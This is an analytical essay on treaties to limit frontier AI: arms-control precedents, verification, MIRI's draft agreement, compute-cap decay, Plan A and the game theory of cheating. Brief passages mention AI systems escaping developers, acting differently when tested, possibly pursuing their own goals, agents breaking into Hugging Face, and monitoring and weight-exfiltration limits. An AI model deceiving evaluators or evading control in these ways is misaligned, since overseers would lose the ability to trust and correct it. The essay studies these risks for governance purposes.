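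The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles are a better precedent. They limited very valuable weapons, and their rules were complicated. Lamberth and Scharre argue that they succeeded because only two countries had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. A compute cap that mainly bound the United States and China would share both advantages. However, the missile treaties generally left each side with enough weapons to deter the other, while a cap on frontier AI would require states to forgo something nobody has built yet. Restraint can be easier when no army depends on the technology, but states can also be reluctant to give up an option whose value they don't know.

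Rules for new technologies have often failed because their drafters guessed wrong about the details. In 1899 European powers banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, released the gas from canisters, which the wording allowed. Restraint can also end by accident. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. Similarly, a government that does not closely watch its own AI companies could break an agreed limit without meaning to, and its rival might not believe that it was an accident.

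Lamberth and Scharre insist less on formal inspections than Wasil and colleagues do, and some of the treaties they count as successes had none. According to CNAS, each side monitored the other under the SALT agreements of the 1970s by its own means, such as satellites, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, perhaps because it is hard to build a battleship unobserved. On this account, states need to be able to see what their rivals are doing. AI agreements would therefore still need inspections or some substitute, because an outsider can see a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

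### Counts across many treaties

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals and students spent two days at Uppsala University working with its database of arms control agreements. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. Almost 40% provide none. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

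Wan and colleagues infer that strong verification requires mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, and that this moment has passed. They may be right, but a count by decade cannot establish it. Perhaps states needed fewer new treaties in the 2000s because those of the 1990s already covered the main weapons. The categories are also loosely applied. The top one is supposed to require checks by an independent body, but its examples include START, under which the two countries inspected each other, and SALT, under which they mostly monitored each other by satellite. The 40% is not a failure rate either, since some agreements without oversight have held for decades.

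Another team at the event, Wan, Miars and colleagues, tried to measure how strong verification is. Their paper, *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including how many ways there are to check compliance, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons. The highest scorers were START I (59), New START (57), the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49). The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although biological weapons are among the most dangerous.

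The team thinks the top four are strong because of political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same reasons to demand inspections and the same ability to insist on them. This fits the three treaties between Washington and Moscow but not the Iran deal, in which Iran alone accepted special limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The Iran deal suggests that a state may accept intrusive checks on AI even without such symmetry, if the other side offers enough. The scores are rough, because the team chose the weights, and the Antarctic Treaty gets only 17 even though it lets parties inspect each other's stations at any time.

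The team expects that states would accept reporting duties more readily than deep access to their AI systems and training data. That is a reasonable guess, but an agreement with light checks would be of little use if its parties mainly feared secret development beyond what the agreement allows.

### Keeping a treaty and being changed by it

Most states keep most of their treaties without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted this in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* but rejected the conclusion that enforcement is therefore unimportant. States choose which treaties to write and sign, and they often write ones that are easy to keep because they ask for little more than the states would have done anyway.

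Suppose ten countries sign a compute cap and nine respect it, but eight of those nine never had enough chips to exceed it. Compliance is 90%, yet the treaty changed the behaviour of one country at most. The treaty's effect is the difference between what states did and what they would have done without it, and nobody can observe the latter. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing members with similar non-members. This would be very hard for the United States and China, since no other country resembles either of them closely enough.

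The selection problem also affects the choice of precedents. If most past treaties were easy and needed no enforcement, a researcher who averages over them will conclude that enforcement hardly matters. That average would be a poor guide to an agreement that made two rivals give up something they badly wanted, because such a treaty would be unusual.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and pooled results from the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in other fields mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature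 under negotiators' control that seemed able to make treaties in those other fields more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, presents stronger enforcement as a way to improve treaties.

Past treaties are not enough to conclude that an AI agreement would probably fail. A human rights treaty asks a government to treat its own citizens better, and other governments lose little if it doesn't. Under a trade treaty, each country gains when the other complies and can raise its own tariffs when the other cheats. An agreement to limit AI would resemble a trade treaty in that each rival would care a great deal about whether the other complied. But exporters notice a new tariff immediately, while a hidden training run might be discovered only after it had changed the balance of power.

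The finding about enforcement has a weakness that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would recognise, which is that states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Treaties with penalties would then perform better even if the penalties had no effect, and adding penalties to an AI agreement might only reduce the number of states that sign it.

### A forecast from earlier negotiations

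In 2023, a forecaster used precedents to estimate how long an AI agreement would take to negotiate. The agreement would regulate AI training runs to prevent catastrophes from systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It would include the United States and China, impose heavy restrictions and require intrusive verification, but it might not be a treaty, at least at first. The forecaster thought the most promising route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally on what they wanted and then negotiate with China, and ranked direct talks between the United States and China second.

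The forecast starts from a "risk awareness moment", when concern about extreme risks from AI becomes high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. The forecaster did not expect such an agreement until policymakers, and probably the public, in at least one of the two countries had reached that point.

The forecaster estimated the time from then until signature by taking the average duration for each of five groups of earlier agreements, called reference classes, and weighting each average by how relevant the group seemed.

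| Reference class | Mean years | Weight | Years × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Richer countries' inspection agreements with the IAEA | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
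| Weighted average | | 100% | 4.54 |

The result is about 4.5 years. The forecaster then lowered it to four, with a 90% interval of two to eight years, mainly because frightened governments would probably negotiate faster than usual. The adjustment is small because they might also stall while they learn which safety measures work best.

The inspection agreements account for more than 40% of the average. Without them, it falls to about 3.3 years (the other four classes contribute 2.66 years and have a combined weight of 80%, and 2.66 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.3). There is a good argument for dropping them, because the forecaster timed them from the day a country joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until its inspection agreement came into force, but timed the other classes only until signature. Many of these countries were also in no hurry. The argument for keeping them is that these countries had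 to settle how foreign inspectors would work on their territory, which may be the slowest part of an AI negotiation too.

The classes also overlap, because the fifth is a subset of the fourth. All five contain only agreements that states eventually made, so four years is an estimate for talks that succeed. The failed attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, took about ten years and would not appear in any of the classes. The forecaster searched hard for data on what share of proposed agreements states ever conclude, but found none.

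The forecaster still put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%. This assumes that policymakers and the public in both countries have had their risk awareness moment, and that people worried about long-term risks from AI push hard for the agreement. On those assumptions, the forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what to propose, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would then follow, which multiply to 42%. Both numbers are the forecaster's own judgement and draw little on precedent. Someone who thought the assumptions had an even chance of being met would put the chance of serious talks by this route at about 20%. The chance of an agreement would be lower still, because the talks would have to finish before a catastrophe made them pointless.

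If the alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026 counted as a risk awareness moment, a four-year wait would put the signing in late 2030, and the interval would run from 2028 to 2034. The alarm probably doesn't count yet, since American officials were still ruling out global governance in September. The forecaster also gave a 70% chance that governments would be following the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing it. That estimate relies heavily on urgency. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force almost two years after the first states signed it.

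### The nuclear analogy

Nuclear weapons appear in all these comparisons, and some critics think researchers rely on the nuclear comparison too much. Unlike a bomb, AI is useful throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, software is harder to detect than uranium, and there has been no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to persuade governments that they face a shared danger.

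Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the analogy is often useful even when the two technologies are not closely similar. It provides warnings, as well as concepts such as deterrence that help people describe rivalry over AI and see where it differs from nuclear rivalry. It also widens the range of proposals that people take seriously, because statesmen did discuss handing atomic energy to an international body between 1944 and 1951. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

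The reply is convincing about concepts, which one can borrow without predicting anything. But a warning is a prediction, so it needs a cause that would operate again. Some warnings have one. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz covers, notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, and concludes that an AI developer should not count on a long secret lead to give it time to make its system safe. This lesson seems to carry over, because AI companies also employ many people whom a foreign service could recruit.

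The lesson of the failed Baruch Plan is less clear. Some of the researchers in the review think the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In that case, a fairer offer might have succeeded, and AI proposals should avoid locking in one country's lead. Others put more weight on growing Cold War tension, secrecy and domestic politics, which a redesigned plan would not have removed. Historians have no fairer version of the plan to compare it with, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

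The review has its own selection problem. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations for AI. These rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but people who think the analogy is useless seldom write detailed nuclear case studies with recommendations for AI. Her finding that researchers draw useful lessons from the analogy is therefore partly a result of how she selected their work.

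### Whether arms control suits AI at all

States have brought other dual-use technologies under control, including nuclear and chemical ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the Perry World House collection, argue that AI is harder to control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and because it is embedded in so much else. States allowed inspectors into nuclear power plants because a visit revealed little else about their armed forces. To establish what an AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its code, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of features a "dead zone" for arms control and consider the idea of an IAEA for AI fundamentally flawed.

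The objection is strongest against rules that permit civilian AI and forbid military AI. A compute cap would not need that distinction, because it would apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, although the real worry was nuclear warheads, because each side could count the other's missiles but could not easily see what was inside them. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Mauricio Baker argues that the problems of verifying AI agreements could shrink to a level that states have handled before, if they focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

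Vaynman and Volpe doubt that chips offer so much control. They describe AI development as too diffuse for a single power to contain, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export restrictions. But the United States imposed those restrictions against China's will. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that one country cannot easily keep chips or AI progress from another, but much weaker evidence that a limit would fail if both countries had accepted it and were helping to check it. The conflict between openness and security would be smaller under a cap, but it would not disappear, because counting chips would still reveal something about a country's military and economic strength.

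In the "AI cartel" they propose instead, leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or digital watermarks, but would not restrict the development of frontier AI. They say this could work only if a party that cheated could not keep a secret advantage for long or gain very much from it, and if being first to artificial general intelligence would not allow a state to eliminate its rivals. If those assumptions are wrong, they write, the temptation to cheat could be too great for anyone to agree to cooperate. Many people who want strict limits on frontier AI believe the assumptions are wrong.

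## What an agreement would limit or require

Governments that want to limit frontier AI development have to decide which part of it to restrict. Developers train a system by running chips for weeks or months, using methods that researchers have worked out. The system's capabilities matter to most people only once somebody uses it. Governments could limit the chips, the training, the research, the capabilities or the use, or they could agree only on lighter duties such as joint safety research.

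| Object of the agreement | Aim | Gaps | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Prevent large secret projects | Uncounted chips, better algorithms | Computing for science and business |
| Compute per training run | Prevent systems much stronger than today's | Better algorithms, new uses of old systems | Useful systems that need large runs |
| Capabilities | Prevent particular dangerous abilities, however they arise | Abilities that tests do not reveal | Anything that needs AI above the ceiling |
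| Research | Keep dangerous systems from becoming cheap to build | Small groups with ordinary computers | Harmless discoveries, openness in science |
| Deployment | Prevent misuse and runaway agents | Systems that developers keep to themselves | Services that people already use |
| Lighter duties | Reduce accidents and misunderstandings | Any development a state wants to pursue | Very few |

A limit on only one part of AI development or use pushes effort towards the others. If an agreement capped only compute, companies would hire more people to improve their algorithms. If it restricted only deployment, they could train stronger systems for their own use. The more ambitious proposals therefore combine several limits, and they differ most on research.

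### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary from MIRI's technical governance team. It aims to keep everyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which the team thinks could take decades. For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the parties would have to assume that anyone who exceeded the treaty's limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

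The limits on training would depend on the size of the run. Developers could freely carry out runs below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to report their code and data in advance and get approval. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the parties would ban training, with possible exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

This ban covers training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so governments can't withdraw them. The draft instead limits post-training, the further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP, so people could keep using old models but not improve them much.

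A second set of rules covers chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, common AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size could pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP unnoticed in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

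The team considered destroying the chips instead. A state that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it. The team decided against this because the world would also lose the AI services it already has. Some supporters of a halt would go further and close the factories that make advanced chips, arguing that a new factory is easier to notice than a new algorithm. One reply is that scarcity makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives a state little advantage when its rivals legally run millions, but it could be decisive if they have almost none.

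The most unusual rules restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that spread the work over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. Officials would class each activity as either controlled, meaning they would monitor it, or prohibited. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, since a method that helps a model learn chemistry from less data may also help it learn other subjects. The team calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but thinks a compute cap would fail without it.

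The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would manage the system day to day. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Every run between the two thresholds, even one by a French university, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

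*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same training thresholds but a different system of governance. A 15-seat council decides most matters by majority, and a developer may go ahead if the new international agency has not replied to its application within thirty days. These rules are fairer to other countries and easier on applicants, but majority voting would let other states outvote the United States or China on the size of the cap, which neither is likely to accept.

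Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They also admit that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They argue that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of abuse of power, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

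They think the agreement is worth these drawbacks even if the chance of human extinction from AI is "only" 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, or who accepts the 10% but doubts that a halt would reduce it by much, could accept every step of the design and still reject the agreement.

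### Why a compute cap decays

A fixed cap becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because developers learn to get more out of each operation. Suppose that an agreement caps training runs at C operations, and that better algorithms make each operation f times as useful every year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what C × fᵗ operations would have achieved at the start. The cap therefore admits a system worth ten times the original limit once fᵗ = 10, which happens after

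t = log 10 / log f years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (f) | Time until the cap admits 10 times as much | Time until it admits 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The last column matters for MIRI's draft because the draft's upper threshold is 100 times its lower one. After a hundredfold gain, a run small enough to need no approval would match one the parties had originally banned.

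Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, which comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. Estimates that Epoch AI and a MIRI researcher published in December 2025 are higher, ranging from about 6 to about 60. The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well language models predict text, while the newer estimates use scores on tests of skill. The highest ones measure how little compute a latecomer needs to match a score that others have already reached. Latecomers can use better data and train on text written by stronger models, so they catch up faster than the leaders advance.

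It is hard to tell which rate would apply under an agreement. If nobody trained stronger models, latecomers would eventually run out of models to copy, so a rate of 60 would probably not last. A cap would also slow the discovery of methods that only large experiments can reveal. One commentator informally guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, or nearly two years' progress at the rate of 3.

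Even the lowest rate would soon cause problems. The draft is now a year old, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP should already achieve what 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount DeepSeek used for V3, would have achieved when the draft appeared. Officials could compensate by lowering the cap by two thirds every year, but they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may own without inspection. That number would fall from sixteen to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the capacity of an H100 at three to ten times that of most home computers, so the rule would start to apply to ordinary home computers after about four years.

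This calculation is rough, because the team chose the 16-chip limit to include some margin of safety. But it explains why people who dislike restrictions on research may still propose them, because without such restrictions, an agreement meant to last for decades would have to become very intrusive or stop working.

### Objections to a long halt

Critics argue that MIRI's draft would slow useful safety research as well as dangerous AI work. Much of this safety research is on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers who wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to wait for two inspectors and could use only methods from an approved list, which would hinder anyone testing a new and safer training method. They would also have no new frontier models to study. The draft's exceptions could reduce these problems, depending on how generously officials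 applied them.

A deeper disagreement is about whether more capable AI would help to solve alignment. If it would, a halt at the level of 2025 would deprive alignment researchers of the best research assistants they could have. Scher and colleagues doubt that relying on AI for this research would work. They argue that early human-level systems might be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that anyone could be confident of getting honest work from a system that might have its own goals. Nobody has evidence that settles this, since it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

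Critics also say the draft lacks a good way to end its limits. It suggests some conditions for loosening them, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, but leaves the details open. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the worry that a complete halt would collapse within years or decades and that the race would resume, perhaps at a worse moment in world politics.

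*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a badly run pause can leave the world worse off than before, because developers could use all the chips accumulated during the pause at once if the agreement ended. AI would then advance faster than it would have without a pause. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. But the United States and China would both have to vote for the limit, which would hurt their own chip industries.

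### Allowing development under conditions

A treaty could also permit large training runs unless inspectors find a reason to stop them. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed such a conditional treaty in 2025, after reviewing earlier proposals for agreements on AI safety. Developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

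MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The conditional treaty uses a compute threshold only to determine who gets audited, so setting it wrong does less harm. If it is too low, auditors waste time on harmless models, but nobody has to give up a useful one.

A conditional treaty would depend entirely on the judgement of its auditors, who would have to recognise an unacceptable risk in time and then order a pause against the wishes of a powerful company and its government. MIRI's team would say that nobody can yet make that judgement reliably. The treaty would give up far fewer benefits in the years when AI turned out to be safe, but would protect people less if the danger were hard to see.

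### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a third approach in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call it Plan A because they recommend it, but they don't claim it will happen. They think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

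The plan begins much like MIRI's. Both countries declare their chips, move them to sites that the other side can audit, and stop new training, which in the scenario lasts for about six months in 2029. After that, the two plans differ. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, existing companies resume training stronger systems in the early 2030s, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together. The companies pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems are roughly at the level of the most brilliant humans.

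During the pause, very large numbers of these systems would work on alignment, medicine and other problems inside guarded data centres. The blog post allows about ten years for this, although in the scenario humans trust AI enough to move on from the pause around 2040. The plan relies on guards and monitoring to control the systems because they may not be fully aligned.

Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, economies grow by more than 100% in some years, and each American receives a yearly payment worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. These figures come from an economic model of conditions nobody has observed. If they are even partly right, MIRI's halt would mean giving up far more than MIRI's list of concessions suggests. Such rapid growth would also bring new dangers, so Plan A confines AI-assisted growth to special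 economic zones that all parties can watch.

Plan A's approach to research is nearly the opposite of MIRI's. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the project's supplements, describes "total research transparency", under which almost every algorithm and experiment would become public immediately. Only a few things would stay secret, above all the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The supplement argues that companies race to find better algorithms because they can keep them from competitors. If every discovery went straight to rivals, companies would have little reason to pay for dangerous ones. Outside experts could also check whether a company's safety claims were true.

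The obvious drawback is that secret projects could use the published algorithms. The supplement gives a "very rough" estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak this way. About 47% would leak if auditors filtered what left the data centres, and 14% if researchers had to live inside them. The supplement accepts these leaks because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than secret projects. It also calls for American and Chinese regulators to slow algorithmic progress directly, so that there is less to leak.

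The claim about incentives is less convincing than the one about scrutiny. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and much of the field has grown through open publication. Scientists often want credit, and a company can profit from being first even if others soon catch up. Outsiders could also use published methods to improve models that anyone can already download. Unlike a compute cap, publication can't be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake.

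To keep model weights from being stolen, the supplement would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. Astral Codex Ten says that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades, but the speed limit alone does not seem to provide that much protection. At that speed, a thief with the whole connection could copy out a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in about twelve days. In practice a thief would have only part of the connection, under public view, and future models may be much larger.

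The policy researcher Séb Krier objects that Plan A would let a small elite decide which research people may do and would cap computing and robotics worldwide. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that American and Chinese regulators would ban the most dangerous lines of research, but replies that everyone could see the evidence behind each ban. This openness would make abuse easier to spot, but it would not give people in other countries a vote on the bans.

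If production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, somebody might secretly gather enough of it to undermine Plan A's limits on compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan could address this by redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or by capping their production and letting companies trade the allowances. Either remedy would also affect the market for home computers, though later and less severely than a halt that let algorithms keep improving.

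### Limits on capabilities

Plan A's moving ceiling limits what AI can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. In principle this is better than a compute limit, because people worry about systems that can build a biological weapon or escape from their developers, and no number of operations is dangerous in itself. A capability limit also does not weaken as algorithms become more efficient, because training a system with a forbidden ability breaks the rule however little compute it takes. MIRI's team would also prefer a capability limit, but settled for a compute limit because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before training it.

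A capability limit usually takes effect late, because the developer learns that a system exceeds the limit only after training and testing it. By then the weights exist, and someone could steal them. Forecasts don't help much, since models have already advanced faster than the experts in GovAI's survey expected.

Tests also find only what testers look for. A system may do badly on a test and then, without more training, do well when someone gives it better instructions or tools. It may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. A test that doesn't find an ability is therefore weaker evidence than one that does, although negotiators would want to rely on both equally.

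A limit set at "the level of top human geniuses" would also be hard to interpret, because current systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a model that proves hard theorems but cannot run a small shop has reached the ceiling. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company that publishes a minor-looking change to its training data. Academics begin to feel that its model has become cleverer, but standard tests show no change. American regulators then have to decide whether to accuse India based only on the academics' impressions.

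With graded levels of response, less would depend on any single threshold. Early signs of a dangerous ability might require a developer to notify other governments, stronger signs might bring joint testing, and still stronger ones a pause. A borderline case would lead to notification or a test before anyone had to decide whether to shut a project down. But states could argue about every level, and a rival could advance gradually without ever doing anything that justified a strong response. Lamberth and Scharre found that clear rules helped past arms control succeed, which favours a firm threshold at the highest level even if the lower levels are flexible.

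Compute and capability limits can also work together. A compute threshold is easy to apply before training, so it can determine which systems need testing, and the test results can then determine what happens to them. The conditional treaty comes close to this. MIRI's draft lets officials examine models below its cap and stop a run if they see worrying behaviour.

### Limits on use

A cap on future training runs would not prevent harm from AI systems that already exist. For example, it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. An agreement could address this by requiring companies to monitor certain uses, keep agents away from critical systems or withhold some abilities from the public.

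MIRI's draft mostly does not restrict the use of existing models, because as of August 2025 the team thought these models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is more than a year old. If models can now do a substantial part of AI research, running them on approved chips could help produce the better algorithms that the draft forbids. Inspectors would then have to look at what the models were doing, which the team expects to be harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to act early.

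From the start, Plan A regulates how AI is used. AI that does AI research may run only in the most heavily guarded data centres. AI that designs chips or studies dangerous diseases may run elsewhere, but its operators must keep records of what it does. Most other uses, including chatbots and legal or medical work, could stay private, although only models somewhat behind the frontier would be exempt from all record-keeping. These rules would burden the public less than a ban on new models. But they require a regulator to decide which category a request belongs in, which can be hard because a question about a virus may come from a doctor or from someone planning an attack.

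### Lighter duties and joint safety research

States unwilling to limit anything can still agree to inform and assist each other, and MIRI's staged path towards its agreement begins with such commitments. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking AI chips at home and fund research on verification. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only then would they negotiate limits.

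The two countries' incident channel resembles part of the second stage. They have reached it without publicly completing the first, so the order may matter less than MIRI suggests. Advance notice of training runs would be a larger step, because each side would learn something about the other's plans while it could still react.

Joint safety research is attractive because both sides gain if neither loses control of its systems. It also gives technical staff from the two countries a reason to meet regularly. But it is risky because safety and capability are hard to separate. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, and possibly a better weapon. In 2025 Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined which areas of technical safety research rivals could work on together. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities,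 expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other, and concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

Verification is a sensible place to start for another reason. Neither government would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone, so their engineers would eventually have to examine it together. They can begin before anyone has agreed on a cap, and the work would be useful for a halt, a conditional treaty or Plan A.

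## Why rivals would join, and what would deter cheating

A government that accepted any of these limits would give up AI progress in return for its rival's restraint. It might do even better by signing the agreement and secretly breaking it. So an agreement has to give each rival a reason to join and a reason not to cheat.

Rivals can join an agreement for different reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer distinguishes three aims of arms control talks: disarmament, stability, and advantage over the other side. He finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. With AI, the same cap could both preserve the American lead and stop it from growing, so the United States might accept it for the first reason and China for the second.

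### Two games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back on frontier AI or race ahead. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them in two games. The numbers are invented, and the other country faces the same ones.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
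| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises don't help, because a country that believes its rival's promise has just as much reason to break its own. An agreement has to change the payoffs, which usually means catching cheaters often enough and penalizing them.

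In the assurance game, each country likes mutual restraint best and races only if it fears that its rival will. Suppose a country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Holding back is therefore the better choice when q is above one half. Visits, shared data and public commitments might be enough to raise both countries' estimates of q above that level, without any penalties. But if both estimates start below it, the countries will race, even though both would be better off holding back.

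The strategic game between the United States and China depends largely on what each government believes about the technology. One that expects to control superintelligence if it gets there first will probably most want to race while its rival holds back, whereas one that agrees with MIRI that nobody could control it has nothing to gain from racing. Good evidence about loss of control would therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as more desirable. The two governments may also misjudge each other, and one that would willingly hold back will still race if it thinks its rival is tempted to.

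Designing an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma is safer, because an agreement that deters a rival tempted to cheat should also reassure one that only fears the other will cheat. But it requires more intrusive inspection than two fearful rivals would need.

### How likely detection has to be

Consider a country that has signed an agreement and is thinking about a secret advance, meaning hidden development beyond what the agreement allows. Let compliance be worth 0 to it. If nobody detects the advance, it gains g. If somebody does, it loses L, because the other side responds. With a probability of detection p, the secret advance is worth on average

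(1 − p) × g − p × L.

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ g / (g + L).

If the gain from cheating is g = 3 and the penalty is L = 2, the probability of detection must be at least 60% to deter cheating. If the penalty rose to 7, a 30% chance would be enough. If the gain rose to 18 with the penalty still at 2, it would take 90%. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, but they need to catch nearly all of them if a secret advance could bring a permanent and decisive advantage, because no realistic penalty would compare with the gain.

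Detection deters cheating only if it comes in time and the other side acts on it. In a paper sceptical of arms control, NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to expose violations and respond seriously, because it wants to protect the arms control process. Such reluctance would greatly weaken deterrence. If the victim responds to only three quarters of the violations it detects, the chance of detection in the example with g = 3 and L = 2 has to be 80%, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If it responds to fewer than 60% of them, even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

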